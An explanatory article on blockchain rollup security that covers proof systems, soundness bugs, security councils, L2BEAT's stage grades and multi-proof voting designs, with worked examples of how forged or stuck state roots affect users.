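# Multiple proof systems, security councils and training wheels in blockchain rollups

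## What can a bug in a rollup's proof system do?

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in common. A rollup is a blockchain that executes transactions away from a larger blockchain, the base chain, and posts its transaction data and results there. The base chain here is Ethereum, which by itself handles only tens of transactions per second. Rollups get around that limit by packing many transactions into one posting. In *Towards a Formal Foundation for Blockchain ZK Rollups*, Chaliasos, Firsov and Livshits (2024) report that zkSync Era, a large rollup, had batches of up to 4,000 transactions, and that all rollups together held more than $37 billion at the time.

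The saving comes from not having Ethereum's computers re-run the rollup's transactions. Instead, the proof system, meaning the whole mechanism on and off the base chain, decides whether a proposed result is correct. The users' money stays on Ethereum, in a contract that pays out according to those results. If a bug makes the proof system accept a false result, the contract can pay one person with other people's deposits. A bug can also stop the system from accepting any correct result, and then nobody can withdraw.

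### One deposit and one withdrawal

Suppose Alice wants to use 10 ether, Ethereum's currency, on a rollup. She sends it to the rollup's bridge contract, a program on Ethereum that holds money under fixed rules. The rollup then creates an equal amount at her address on the rollup, as ethereum.org's guide *Optimistic Rollups* describes. The contract keeps her original ether in one pool with everyone else's deposits, and her balance on the rollup is an entry in a ledger.

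Suppose Alice pays Bob 3 ether on a rollup. An operator, the sequencer, orders her payment with other people's, executes them all and posts the batch to Ethereum, where anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. The operator also posts a state root, a short cryptographic fingerprint of all balances and contracts on the rollup at that moment. To compute it, the operator arranges the accounts as the leaves of a tree and hashes them together in pairs until one value remains. Any change to a balance gives a different root. A short list of hashes, called a Merkle proof, is enough to show that an entry lies under a given root, so the contract on Ethereum can store only the root.

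At first the root is only a proposal. If the rollup uses validity proofs, the contract accepts the root only with a cryptographic proof that it is correct. If the rollup is "optimistic", the root stands unless somebody shows that it is wrong within a set time, usually about seven days.

Now Alice withdraws her remaining 7 ether. On the optimistic rollup OP Mainnet this takes three transactions, which Optimism's *Withdrawal flow* sets out:

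1. On the rollup, Alice starts the withdrawal. The rollup takes the 7 ether off her balance and records the withdrawal in a dedicated contract.
2. Once a root that covers the record is on Ethereum, she submits a Merkle proof there that the record lies under that root.
3. After seven days she submits a last transaction, and the contract on Ethereum pays her.

The wait starts with her second transaction, so she cannot skip it by choosing an old root that has already been upheld in a dispute. The dispute over the root must also have ended with the root upheld. Optimism's *Bridge Integration* specifies a further delay, which gives a guardian time to cancel a dispute that ended wrongly. On Base, a rollup with the same three steps, anyone may submit the second and third transactions for a user. Users who don't want to wait can sell their claim to a liquidity provider, who pays them immediately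 for a fee.

At the payout step, the contract checks that a withdrawal record lies under an accepted root. It does not check whether Alice ever owned 7 ether, so it relies on the root being correct.

### Four ways to judge a state root

A fraud proof is evidence, submitted by a challenger during the challenge period, that a proposed root is wrong. Whoever proposes a root puts up a bond and loses it if the root is false. Anyone who re-runs the posted transactions and gets a different root can open a dispute. Some schemes then replay the disputed transaction on Ethereum, which is expensive. The newer method is a bisection game. The proposer cuts the disputed computation into two halves, the challenger picks the half it rejects, and they repeat this until a single step is left, which the contract on Ethereum checks. A dispute over a billion steps takes about thirty rounds, and a party that misses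 its deadline forfeits. One honest challenger is enough to defeat a false root, provided that the code that decides the dispute is correct.

With a validity proof, the proposer must supply a cryptographic proof that the root is right before the contract accepts it. People often call these ZK (zero-knowledge) proofs, though some rollups use them only because they are short, and hide nothing with them. Engineers translate the computation into equations, known as constraints, and the prover shows that it has values satisfying all of them. *SoK* (Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2024), a survey of flaws in such systems, illustrates how awkward this translation can be with the example of stating that a number *x* is not zero. The direct equation for this is inefficient, so the prover supplies a second number *h* and the constraint requires that *x* · *h* = 1, which no *h* can satisfy when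 *x* is zero. If a developer forgets that constraint, the honest prover's software still computes the right *h* and its proofs still verify, but a dishonest prover can set *x* to zero.

A zkVM is a general-purpose system that produces a validity proof that a given program ran correctly, so developers don't have to write constraints themselves. Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis (2025), in *ARGUZZ*, describe its four stages. A compiler turns the program, often written in Rust, into instructions for a simple processor design, usually RISC-V. The zkVM runs these instructions and records a trace, the prover turns the trace into a proof, and the verifier checks the proof. One set of constraints covers every program, so a missing constraint for a single instruction endangers everything that uses that instruction. Kadianakis (2025), writing for the Ethereum Foundation in *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2*,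 reports that the time to prove an Ethereum block had fallen from 16 minutes to 16 seconds, and names security as the remaining problem.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is isolated hardware that signs a statement of what code it ran and what the output was. A contract on Ethereum can check this signature instead of a mathematical proof of the computation. This takes little computation and works with ordinary code, but it depends on the chip's security, because anyone who extracts the signing key can sign any root.

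### A forged root and a stuck one

Suppose 100 users have each deposited 10 ether in a rollup, so its bridge contract holds 1,000 ether. One user, Mallory, finds a soundness bug, a flaw that lets a false result pass the proof system. She writes a false version of the ledger that includes a withdrawal of 1,000 ether in her name, computes its state root and gets the proof system to accept it. She then follows the normal withdrawal process. Her Merkle proof is valid because the withdrawal is recorded under the accepted root, so the contract pays her the 1,000 ether.

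The bug could instead be a completeness failure, which leaves a true result without an acceptable proof. The contract then accepts no new root, and withdrawals stop.

| | Before | After Mallory's forged root | During a completeness failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ether in the bridge contract | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Ether the other 99 users see on the rollup | 990 | 990 | 990 |
| Ether those 99 users can get out | 990 | 0 | 0 until someone repairs it |

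Mallory can steal up to the whole pot, however little she deposited herself. Kadianakis writes that attackers who can forge a proof "can forge anything". A completeness failure causes a delay, which is serious when an attacker can trigger it deliberately by sending a transaction that the prover cannot handle. If nobody has the power to repair the system, the delay is permanent.

Real bugs of both sorts can be tiny. Hochrainer and colleagues built a tool that runs a program with a known answer inside a zkVM, alters the prover's behavior at one instruction, and checks whether the unmodified verifier still accepts the proof. In RISC Zero, a zkVM already in production use, they made an instruction divide 7 by 7 where the program called for 7 divided by 5. The verifier accepted the resulting proof that 7 divided by 5 leaves a remainder of 0, when the correct remainder is 2. The same bug affected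 every instruction with three register operands. Earlier audits had missed it, and the developers paid a $50,000 bounty.

A bug can also cause the opposite failure, in which a valid program cannot be proved. *Introducing zkvmBlast* (Chaliasos, Ochoa and Thakore, 2026) describes a program that adds 7 and 3 and writes the result to a register that RISC-V fixes at zero. RISC-V allows this and discards the 10. Versions of two zkVMs, SP1 and Pico, could not prove the program because one part of the constraints required the result to be 10 and another required it to be 0.

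The second bug is noticed the first time someone runs such a program, because the prover fails on it. When the rollup Scroll hit a proving failure in August 2025, its monitoring raised an alert during normal operation, and a new verifier was in place the next day. The remainder bug causes no failure in normal operation. Honest provers compute correct remainders, so their proofs are of true statements and verify just as they would with the missing check in place. A year without problems is therefore good evidence that nobody has attacked the system, but very little evidence that it is secure. Outsiders who re-run the posted transactions would notice a forged root, but if the rollup pays out soon after a proof arrives, they may notice only after the money has gone.

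It is hard to say how common each kind of bug is, because the ratio found probably depends more on how people search than on the software. Of the 141 flaws in the 2024 survey by Chaliasos and colleagues, 124 threatened soundness and 14 completeness, but most of the 141 came from the serious findings in security audits, and auditors look for bugs that allow theft. Hochrainer and colleagues, whose tool tests for both kinds, found three soundness bugs and eight completeness bugs across six zkVMs.

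Optimistic rollups have soundness bugs too, because a flaw in the code that judges the bisection game can let the wrong side win. Optimism's *Disclosing two fault proof system vulnerabilities* describes such flaws on a test network. Optimism rated them medium severity, partly because the delay before payout left time to cancel a wrong result.

The weakness can also be in the mathematics. Many proof systems have relied on unproven conjectures for part of their security, and researchers have recently disproved some of those conjectures. Kadianakis gives the example of a system advertised as having 100 bits of security that may really have 80. Each bit doubles an attacker's work, so losing 20 bits makes an attack take about a million times less work. On 6 December 2026 the Ethereum Foundation warned that BN254, an elliptic curve that many zero-knowledge proofs use, "should now be treated as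 insecure". Abrams (2026) reports in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* that the foundation considers Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets safe. The warning centred on Tornado Cash, a privacy tool that, like a rollup's bridge, pools many people's deposits and pays them out when given a valid proof. According to White, in *Assume it's cooked*, the foundation's researcher Justin Drake saw a "material chance" that one forged proof could drain it.

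### Why rollups launch before anyone trusts their proofs

Nobody can change Tornado Cash's contracts, so with about $491 million inside, the foundation could only advise users to withdraw their money. Most rollup teams have kept a way to intervene. In *Proposed milestones for rollups taking off training wheels*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2022) explains that projects usually launch while their technology is immature, so that users and applications can start to gather, and a group of people keeps the power to force the right outcome if the code has a bug. He calls these temporary human powers training wheels.

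Waiting for a proof system that everyone trusts could take very long, since the software keeps changing and reviewers keep finding bugs. In July 2026, Chaliasos and Pham reported in *AI meets Cryptography 2* that their AI auditor had found a critical soundness bug in a library of the zkVM OpenVM. In November 2026, Scroll fixed a verifier flaw that it said nobody had exploited (EconoTimes, *Scroll Says 748 Finalizations During Vulnerability Period Used Regular Proofs*).

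The simplest training wheel is a restriction on who may submit proofs. Scroll said that an earlier OpenVM bug, in April 2025, posed little practical danger to its users because outsiders could not submit a forged proof. Permitted submitters still could, so under this restriction users have to trust them.

Four further safeguards are in use or under construction. Several different proof systems can check the same root, so that a bug in one is not enough to pass a false result. A security council, a named group of people, can override the proof system or replace the contracts at once if a high share of its members agree. Delays on withdrawals leave time to catch a false root, and delays on upgrades give users time to leave before new code takes effect. The monitoring site L2BEAT publicly grades rollups under *The Stages Framework*, which lets users see how far a rollup still depends on people,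 though a good grade doesn't guarantee that the code is free of bugs.

A council acts through a multisignature contract, or multisig, which carries out an order only when enough of its keyholders have signed. Under a "6 of 8" rule, any six of the eight keyholders can act, so an emergency repair can go ahead even if two members have lost their keys or are asleep. Any three can block an action by refusing to sign, and a thief would need six keys. In general, a rule of *k* of *n* requires *k* keyholders to act and *n* − *k* + 1 to block. Buterin proposed 6 of 8 as a minimum, with enough members from outside the company behind the rollup to block an action, which here means at least three. The company then has at most five seats and cannot act alone.

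Thresholds vary a good deal. In 2024, the rollup of the trading platform dYdX was under a 3-of-5 multisig, and Chaliasos and colleagues pointed out in their formal analysis that three rogue keyholders could hijack it. According to L2BEAT, one rollup replaced an independent 9-of-12 council with a 3-of-4 multisig of its own team in June 2026. The threshold can also depend on the action. In the ZKsync protocol, 3 of the council's 12 members are enough to freeze everything, according to ZK Nation's *Incident Report*.

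| Rule | Keyholders needed to act | Refusals needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 of 8 | 6 | 3 |
| 9 of 12 | 9 | 4 |
| 3 of 12 (freeze only) | 3 | 10 |

A low threshold makes sense for a freeze, because three panicky or dishonest members can then cause a stoppage but cannot take the deposits. Replacing the contracts is riskier, because whoever can do that can write a new rule for who gets paid.

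## How are rollups graded by their reliance on people?

In November 2022, almost every rollup had a group of people who could overrule its proofs, and ordinary users had trouble finding out what that group could do. L2BEAT published the details, but in technical jargon. Buterin suspected that some teams would rather discuss a trustless future than their present arrangements. In *Proposed milestones for rollups taking off training wheels*, he suggested sorting rollups into three stages. The stages would give teams a public target, so they wouldn't always put more visible features ahead of reducing the need for trust. He didn't want teams to race, and wrote that they should take the training wheels off "only when they are ready".

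His Stage 0 let a multisig post state roots without proofs, provided that all transactions went onto Ethereum, anyone could run software to recompute the state and raise an alarm, and users could force a withdrawal without the operator. At Stage 1, a working proof system decided which roots counted, but a council with a threshold of 6 of 8 or stricter could overrule it. Any upgrade route with a lower threshold needed a delay of at least seven days, so that nobody could use an upgrade to change the outcome of a dispute in progress. At Stage 2, as long as the code had no bugs, no group could post a root that differed from the code's output, even by unanimous vote. A council could still step in when a bug was undeniable, such as when two independent proof systems disagreed or one system proved two different roots from the same data.

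One reader asked Buterin what would happen if an attacker could drain the funds within days but the fix had to wait out a 30-day upgrade delay. He replied, "Then we're screwed, and that is a risk that we have to take." A majority with the power to fix broken code quickly can also use that power to damage code that works. The best compromise he could offer was to let people act only when several proof systems disagree.

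L2BEAT's team tried the scheme out in the same thread, placing Optimism at Stage 0 because it had no fraud proofs, Arbitrum at Stage 1 and a small rollup called Fuel V1 at Stage 2. Some projects were hard to place, such as Starknet, which had never posted a state update without a validity proof but whose developers had deliberately left decentralizing its operators until last. L2BEAT acknowledged in *Rollup maturity ranking proposal* that a ranking puts projects on a single scale even though they differ in several respects. It kept the single scale anyway and announced the finished framework in *Rollup Stages* in June 2023.

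### What each stage requires now

L2BEAT has tightened the rules several times since. To reach Stage 0, a chain must now:

- call itself a rollup;
- post its state roots on Ethereum;
- publish on Ethereum all the data that anyone would need to reconstruct its state;
- make available the source code of software that does the reconstruction;
- have a proof system that really decides whether a proposed root is correct;
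- if it is optimistic, let at least five outsiders submit fraud proofs.

The central rule of Stage 1 is that, apart from bugs, no one can block a withdrawal indefinitely or push an invalid one through without compromising at least 75% of the security council. The council needs at least eight members and a 75% threshold. Its members should come from different companies and jurisdictions, under public names or pseudonyms, and L2BEAT counts several keys held by one organization as one member. Anyone outside the council may upgrade the contracts only if users first get seven days to leave. Optimistic rollups also needed a challenge period of at least seven days until an April 2026 update, listed in L2BEAT's *Methodology & Framework*, cut the minimum to five.

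At Stage 2, anyone may submit fraud proofs. Users get at least 30 days to leave before an unwanted upgrade, even if the rollup's token holders voted for it. The council may act only on errors that a contract on Ethereum can detect on its own, and the 30-day wait does not apply to those. L2BEAT's example is Polygon zkEVM, whose contracts enter an emergency mode if someone submits two different valid proofs for the same batches.

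Trusted hardware does not qualify for the top grade. In *Keynote*, a conference talk, L2BEAT's founder Bartek Kiepuszewski (2024) explained that with SGX, a common type of trusted hardware made by Intel, Intel could submit a proof and steal or freeze funds without Ethereum detecting it.

### Paying council members to do nothing

Buterin's 2022 proposal already included the 75% threshold, and L2BEAT wrote it into a formal definition of a security council in December 2023. L2BEAT reckons that this threshold leaves the proof system with at least half of the power. L2BEAT introduced the broader rule about withdrawals in January 2025 because it had noticed that a council could fail without any member signing anything.

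OP Mainnet was the clearest case. L2BEAT had graded it Stage 1 in June 2024. If the open fraud-proof system had a bug, the Optimism Foundation could switch to a restricted mode in which only the foundation proposed and challenged roots. The safeguard was a 10-of-13 council that could cancel a bad root within the challenge period. L2BEAT's *Stages update* describes the attack that this left open to the foundation:

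1. It switches the rollup to the restricted mode.
2. It bribes four council members to do nothing, which leaves nine, one short of the ten needed.
3. It proposes a false root.
4. It waits seven days and takes everything in the bridge.

Raising the threshold makes this worse. Under a 13-of-13 rule, one idle member would be enough.

Kiepuszewski thinks the two kinds of bribe differ greatly in practice. Someone might accept $10 million to lose a key or take a long flight, then call it bad luck. They would be less likely to accept a bribe to sign a theft, especially if their name is public. While open fraud proofs are running, any outsider can defeat a false root, so the attacker would need ten members willing to sign.

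L2BEAT found the same weakness in other rollups. On ZKsync Era, an administrator could install a filter that blocked chosen transactions. Removing it took a council supermajority, so a bribed minority could keep it in place. Starknet planned to have its council force censored transactions through, again with a 75% threshold. L2BEAT suggested letting a minority of under 25% force them through instead, so that censorship would need the agreement of more than 75% of the council. L2BEAT also stopped accepting unlimited pauses by groups outside the council. Such a pause must now expire, and the group must wait before pausing again.

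Projects had six months to adapt before the rule took effect on 31 July 2025. The rule still allows a council to do jobs, such as protecting users from censorship, that the code must do by itself at Stage 2.

### Chains with no proof system

The bottom of the scale also needed work. Launching a chain had become easy, with companies selling it as a service, and Kiepuszewski said in November 2024 that most of the roughly 100 chains then running had no proof system. Some chains built with Arbitrum's software had one, but only the party proposing state roots could challenge them. Under the 2022 proposal, a chain with only a multisig could still hold a Stage 0 grade, and calling it a rollup suggested to users that it had Ethereum's security.

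Under L2BEAT's *The Recategorization*, in effect since 19 June 2025, a chain without a working proof system gets no stage and is listed in a separate tab called "Others". The proof system must be sound, meaning that operators cannot simply post a false root, but it need not be complete, so a chain that might get stuck can still keep its stage. L2BEAT chose this rule over adding a "Stage 0+" for chains that had proofs but fell short of Stage 1.

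The same document covers validiums and optimiums, which resemble rollups but store their transaction data outside Ethereum. Kiepuszewski had complained that many such chains kept the data on what might as well be a server in somebody's basement. If a chain relies on a committee to vouch that the data is available, the committee needs at least five outside members, and an honest third of its members must be enough to block a false claim.

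According to Bankless' August 2025 article *Keeping L2s Honest*, only 26 of the 136 projects L2BEAT reviewed kept their status as rollups, validiums or optimiums.

### Checking what the verifier checks

Outsiders may be unable to inspect a proof system even if it works. The contract on Ethereum identifies the program it verifies by a short number, such as a hash or a verification key, and nobody can tell from the number what the program does. L2BEAT proposed rules on this in *New Stage 1 requirements for ZK setups* in November 2025 and extended them to optimistic rollups in *New Stage 1 requirements for L2 proving systems* in February 2026.

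One of the rules concerns trusted setups. Some validity proofs depend on public parameters that people generate once, at the start, from secret random numbers. Anyone who keeps the secret can forge proofs, even if the code has no bugs. The usual precaution is a ceremony with many participants, which is safe as long as at least one of them destroys their share of the secret. L2BEAT rates these setups by color, and a rollup with a red-rated setup can no longer qualify for Stage 1.

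| New Stage 1 rule | Reason | Projects that L2BEAT named as failing |
|---|---|---|
| No red-rated trusted setup | Nobody should hold a secret that forges proofs | Facet V1, Zircuit, Loopring |
| Published source code for provers | Users can prove blocks themselves if the operator stops | None |
| Reproducible verifiers | Outsiders can rebuild the contract and confirm what it checks | Lighter |
| Reproducible programs | Outsiders can match the number on Ethereum to the published program | None |

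An operator may also be able to choose between verifiers with a switch in the transaction it sends. Every verifier it can choose must then comply, and L2BEAT urges teams to disable old ones explicitly. L2BEAT says that chains built on the ZK Stack and OP Stack, two widely used software kits, already have workable instructions for regenerating their programs' identifiers.

Lighter, a trading platform with its own rollup, is an important exception. It had not published the source code of one of its verifiers. According to L2BEAT's *Activity*, Lighter handled about 1,630 of the 1,810 user operations per second on all rollups on 29 October 2026, or around 90%. Eight months earlier, L2BEAT had judged that Lighter could not meet the new Stage 1 rules.

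These rules help people look for bugs, but a project can satisfy all of them and still have a bug. For example, letting everyone rebuild a verifier doesn't fix a missing constraint like the one in RISC Zero.

### How many rollups are at each stage

Bankless published the last full list of Stage 1 chains in August 2025. It had eight: Arbitrum One, Starknet, Base, OP Mainnet, Unichain, Ink, Scroll and Kinto. The last six had just upgraded to meet the new rules. In October 2026, L2BEAT's activity list still included all of them except Kinto, and classed all seven as rollups. They may not all still be at Stage 1, because projects can drop to a lower stage. The rollup that swapped its 9-of-12 council for a 3-of-4 team multisig in June 2026 no longer meets the Stage 1 rule on councils.

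Later counts are vaguer. In May 2026, Seidl's *Which Ethereum L2s are Stage 1 or Stage 2 rollups?* put "only a handful" of rollups at Stage 1 and very few at Stage 2.

Few rollups have reached Stage 2. CryptoGlobe (2024) reported Fuel V1 and DeGate V1 there in June 2024. Facet later announced that it was the first general-purpose rollup, open to any kind of application, to reach Stage 2. By June 2026 the privacy rollup Aztec said it had reached Stage 2 too. The Defiant's *Aztec Reaches L2Beat Stage 2* reports that an on-chain governance action removed admin control over Aztec's rollup contract and froze its code. Facet gets little use. L2BEAT counted 931 user operations on it in the 30 days to 29 October 2026, or about 31 a day. Facet's grade also looks doubtful under the 2026 rules because Facet V1 fails the one on trusted setups, although L2BEAT's list of failures didn't mention the Facet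 Bluebird version.

Of the 81 chains besides Ethereum on L2BEAT's activity list that day, 19 were rollups, three were validiums or optimiums and 59 were "Other". On 24 October 2026, L2BEAT's *Value Secured* listed $30.94 billion on rollups, $8.04 billion on "Others" and $0.28 billion on validiums and optimiums. Most chains therefore lack an adequate proof system, but nearly four fifths of the money is on chains that have one. Base alone holds almost half of the rollup money.

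In a post of 3 February 2026, reproduced by ForkLog, Buterin wrote that progress to Stage 2 had been "far slower and more difficult than originally expected". Ethereum itself was meanwhile growing faster, and he concluded that people should stop thinking of rollups as branded pieces of Ethereum and that rollups should offer something Ethereum lacks, such as privacy or very low latency. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum fees are plummeting so fast* described Stage 2 at that point as "still basically empty".

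Bankless welcomed the post as a healthy shift that would force rollups to build something new. In *What Does Vitalik's Shifting Perspective on Layer 2 Mean?*, c4lvin had more sympathy for Arbitrum and Optimism, which had worked for years towards Stage 2 and could have spent some of that effort on attracting users and applications. c4lvin thinks adoption has always decided which chains succeed, rather than technical progress alone.

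Projects have good reasons for going slowly. Asked why they don't build towards even Stage 1, Kiepuszewski cited complexity, time, cost and a shortage of talent. Seidl also cites caution about bugs. Seidl's organization, growthepie, has received grants from Optimism, but Buterin's original advice also supports such caution.

### What a high grade leaves out

The stages measure how much power particular people have over a rollup, not how likely its code is to fail. L2BEAT acknowledges that a team could easily launch a very unsafe project at Stage 2, with an experimental proof system or contracts that nobody has properly audited. If the code had no bugs, a higher stage would always be safer. If the code has bugs, a higher stage is safer only if the team waits to give up its powers until the people who hold them pose a greater danger than the code.

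Nobody can now change Aztec's rollup contract to steal deposits, but this also means that nobody can repair a flaw in it, as with Tornado Cash.

The grade also covers only part of the money on a rollup. Of the $14.94 billion on Base in October 2026, $2.73 billion had come through the rollup's own bridge, the route the Stage 1 rule protects. Another $7.16 billion was in tokens issued directly on Base. The remaining $5 billion or so had come through outside bridges, which have their own risks. *Ethereum Settlement Score (ESS)*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, would count the risks from bridge providers alongside those from councils and operators.

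Single-purpose chains have a similar gap. An early version of dYdX held a Stage 1 grade because its operators couldn't block withdrawals. But its only currency was USDC, a dollar token whose issuer, Circle, could have stopped any user from withdrawing. L2BEAT decided to mark such chains visually without changing their grade, since users accept the issuer's power when they choose the token.

A right to leave may also be hard to use. *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups*, a December 2025 study of 129 projects, includes the usability of forced transactions among the factors that affect users' risk. The Stage 1 rule requires that a way out exist, but this may not help users who can't work out how to use it.

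In July 2025 L2BEAT said it was researching a separate measure of security against bugs, and that the main obstacle was reviewing the quality of audits across so many projects. On 27 August 2026 it proposed a different approach, an "ossification score", which it describes as a measure of how code hardens by securing value over time, built on an open dataset of past exploits. The proposal was still under discussion in October.

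A large deposit rewards anyone who finds a bug, so code that has held a billion dollars for two years has probably survived more attempts to exploit it than code that has held a thousand dollars. A long record of holding large deposits is therefore better evidence of security than a lack of incidents alone. It still depends on attackers having looked in the right place with the right tools. Tornado Cash's contracts had held large sums for years before anyone warned that the curve they relied on was weak.

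### Do projects build to the grade?

Some rollup projects clearly care about their grades. Facet's announcement shows a row of green check marks for L2BEAT's risk categories. BeInCrypto reported that Base's creator said he was proud of reaching Stage 1. Six rollups upgraded in time for the new rules in the summer of 2025, and Buterin publicly praised them shortly afterward. Kiepuszewski had said that social pressure was the only tool available, and Buterin added to that pressure by promising to endorse only rollups at Stage 1 or above. The Ethereum Foundation's maturity ratings also draw on the stages, so a low grade can hurt a project on more than one list.

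Building to a grade can be good for users if the grade measures a real risk. To stay at Stage 1, OP Mainnet had to close a specific way to rob its users. But a grade can miss risks that its rules don't cover. Facet's core contracts are immutable, which earns full marks. Yet according to L2BEAT's *Stages update proposal*, the Facet team also deployed two escrows, contracts that hold users' tokens, and one relied on an account with a single key to validate withdrawals. L2BEAT proposed separating escrows from the rollup's stage. That would be fair to a rollup whose escrows belong to third parties, but the Stage 2 label would give little protection to a user with tokens in Facet's weaker escrow.

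The grade seems to matter much less outside the leading group. Kiepuszewski blamed the companies that sell ready-made chains and wondered whether users care. Two of the four busiest chains on L2BEAT's list in October 2026, RISE and Robinhood Chain, were in the "Other" category and had no stage.

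## How can several proof systems decide on one result?

A Stage 2 rollup has given up most of its human overrides, so it needs another protection against bugs. In October 2022, in slides titled *Hardening rollups with multi-proofs*, Buterin proposed using two or more different proof systems to check each state root, which makes the chain a multi-proof rollup. The constraints for one proof system, the PSE ZK-EVM, ran to 34,469 lines of code, and he didn't expect that much code to be free of bugs "for a long long time".

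Whether an attacker then needs a bug in two systems at once depends on how the contract on Ethereum counts the approvals.

### Three voting rules

Under a 1-of-2 rule, the contract accepts a root if either of two proof systems approves it. Under a 2-of-2 rule, both must approve it. Under a 2-of-3 rule, any two of three are enough.

Suppose each system independently has a 5% chance of containing a soundness bug that Mallory finds and can use. The 5% is chosen to keep the arithmetic simple and is not an estimate.

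- With 2-of-2, Mallory needs a bug in both systems. The chance of that is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%.
- With 1-of-2, a bug in either will do. Both systems are sound with a chance of 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, so Mallory succeeds in the other 9.75% of cases.
- With 2-of-3, exactly two systems fail with a chance of 3 × 0.05² × 0.95, or 0.7125%, and all three fail with a chance of 0.0125%. Together that is about 0.73%.

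Suppose instead that each system has a 5% chance of refusing a true root. Under 2-of-2, one refusal stalls the rollup, so the chance of a stall is 9.75%. Under 1-of-2, the rollup stalls only if both systems refuse, so the chance is 0.25%. Under 2-of-3, two refusals stall the rollup, so the chance is again about 0.73%.

| Rule | Chance of accepting a false root | Chance of stalling on a true one |
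|---|---|---|
| One system alone | 5% | 5% |
| 1-of-2 | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| 2-of-2 | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.73% | 0.73% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.01% | 14.26% |

Agreement among proof systems is counted the same way as agreement among a council's keyholders. With two systems, a rollup can reduce one kind of failure only by making the other more likely, but a third system lets it reduce both.

The benefit depends heavily on how good the systems are. If each fails 20% of the time, a 2-of-3 vote still fails 10.4% of the time, about half as often as a single system. If each fails 1% of the time, the vote fails about 0.03% of the time. The systems don't have to be equally good. If a TEE fails 20% of the time and the other two systems each fail 5% of the time, the 2-of-3 rule accepts a false root 2.15% of the time. That is better than relying on one of the good systems, but much worse than requiring both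 to agree, because the weak system can supply one of the two approvals an attacker needs.

All of these figures assume independence, which two systems that share code or cryptography don't have.

### Choosing between theft and delay

Many developers would rather risk the chain stalling than funds being stolen. In *The Endgame for Decentralization in the OP Ecosystem is Stage 2*, OP Labs, the company that develops Optimism's software, lists "safety over liveness" as a guiding principle, even if that means temporarily halting the chain.

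Justin Drake applied the same preference in *2FA zk-rollups using SGX*. Under his 2-of-2 rule, a root needs both a validity proof and a signature from an SGX chip, just as a bank login may need both a password and a code from a phone. If someone breaks the chip, the rollup is still as safe as it would be with the validity proof alone.

The chip requirement gives the rollup a second way to get stuck. Intel must vouch for each chip when the chip registers its key, and might one day refuse. Drake suggested registering hundreds of chips before launch, so that the rollup could continue without Intel's help. The rollup's governance could also remove the requirement, or it could expire automatically after a fixed time. These solutions are reasonable for a rollup whose managers can change the contracts quickly. A Stage 2 rollup has more reason to want a third proof system, because its 30-day upgrade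 delay would keep withdrawals frozen for a month before a broken check could be removed.

*Surge & State Root Progression Protocols* describes a simple 2-of-3 vote. In Surge, a rollup project, agreeing proofs from any two of its three systems establish a state root. But the three systems may work at very different speeds, and an optimistic system takes days to give a meaningful approval.

### Buterin's two-of-three design

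In March 2025, Buterin proposed a version that takes the difference in speed into account. *A simple L2 security and finalization roadmap* combines a ZK system, a TEE and an optimistic system under these rules:

- If the ZK system and the TEE both approve a root, it becomes final at once.
- If only one of them approves it, it becomes final after seven days, and only if the optimistic dispute game also clearly favors it.
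- An optional security council may change the TEE's program without delay. It may change the ZK or optimistic system only after 30 days.
- The council might also get the right to upgrade a proof system at once if that system provably contradicts itself.

The optimistic system matters only when something goes wrong, so Alice's withdrawal would normally no longer take a week. Buterin expected market makers, who move money between chains for a living, to complete a round trip in an hour or much less.

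| What goes wrong | Who approves the root | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | ZK and TEE | True root final at once |
| ZK system can't prove a true root | TEE and optimistic | True root final after seven days |
| TEE goes offline | ZK and optimistic | True root final after seven days |
| ZK system and TEE both fail on a true root | Optimistic only | Rollup stalls until someone repairs one of them |
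| Mallory has a ZK soundness bug | ZK only | False root fails if anyone challenges it in time |
| Mallory has a stolen TEE key | TEE only | False root fails if anyone challenges it in time |
| Mallory has both | ZK and TEE | False root final at once |

If each system has a 5% chance of passing a false root, the last row has a chance of 0.25%. The other 0.475% of the 2-of-3 figure comes from cases in which the optimistic system fails along with exactly one of the others. Those cases are less dangerous because a soundness bug doesn't stop the ZK system from proving the true root. An honest prover can get approval for that root from both the ZK system and the TEE while Mallory's false root is still in its one-week challenge period. The main danger is therefore that the ZK system and the TEE both fail.

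Engineers from Base asked in the roadmap's discussion thread why the council could change the TEE's program immediately but had to wait 30 days to change the ZK system. The voting rule suggests why. A council that can rewrite the TEE's program effectively controls the TEE's vote, one of the two it needs to finalize a root. If it could also rewrite the ZK system immediately, it would control both votes and could finalize any root.

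Immediate control over the TEE lets the council replace a compromised program the same day, but it also lets a dishonest council take all the money at once with only one ZK soundness bug. The design protects users from a dishonest council if the ZK system works, and from a faulty ZK system if the council is honest and the TEE is secure.

### Why each system gets one vote

Buterin argued that this was the only arrangement to meet his goals. Suppose there are three votes to hand out and a root needs two. The candidates are the ZK system, the TEE, the optimistic system and the security council, and *zk*, *tee*, *op* and *sc* are the numbers of votes they get. His goals then become three inequalities:

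- *zk* + *tee* ≥ 2, because roots should normally become final at once, and the optimistic system and the council are both too slow to help with that.
- *tee* + *sc* < 2, because trusted hardware and trusted people must not be able to finalize a root by themselves.
- *zk* < 2, because ZK systems have too many bugs to decide alone.

The ZK system can have at most one vote, so the TEE needs at least one for the two to reach the threshold together. The TEE and the council can have only one vote between them, so the TEE has exactly one and the council has none. The ZK system must then have one too, and the optimistic system has the remaining vote.

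The algebra is right, but each premise could be different. The design includes a TEE because users want fast withdrawals. If they could accept a week's wait, the ZK system, the optimistic system and the council could have one vote each. Buterin's 2022 slides had already described that arrangement, with the council breaking ties between two proof systems. It needs no trusted hardware, but every withdrawal is slow. In *I think it's ok to allow stage 1 rollups shorter withdrawal windows*, Buterin says the wait matters because liquidity providers have their own money tied up in the meantime. He estimates that cutting seven days to between 10 and 60 minutes would reduce their costs by a factor of 168 to 1,000, which is just the ratio of the waiting times. Greg, a developer who replied in the thread, noted that providers can also rebalance through an exchange, sometimes in about 20 minutes, so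 the actual saving is harder to calculate.

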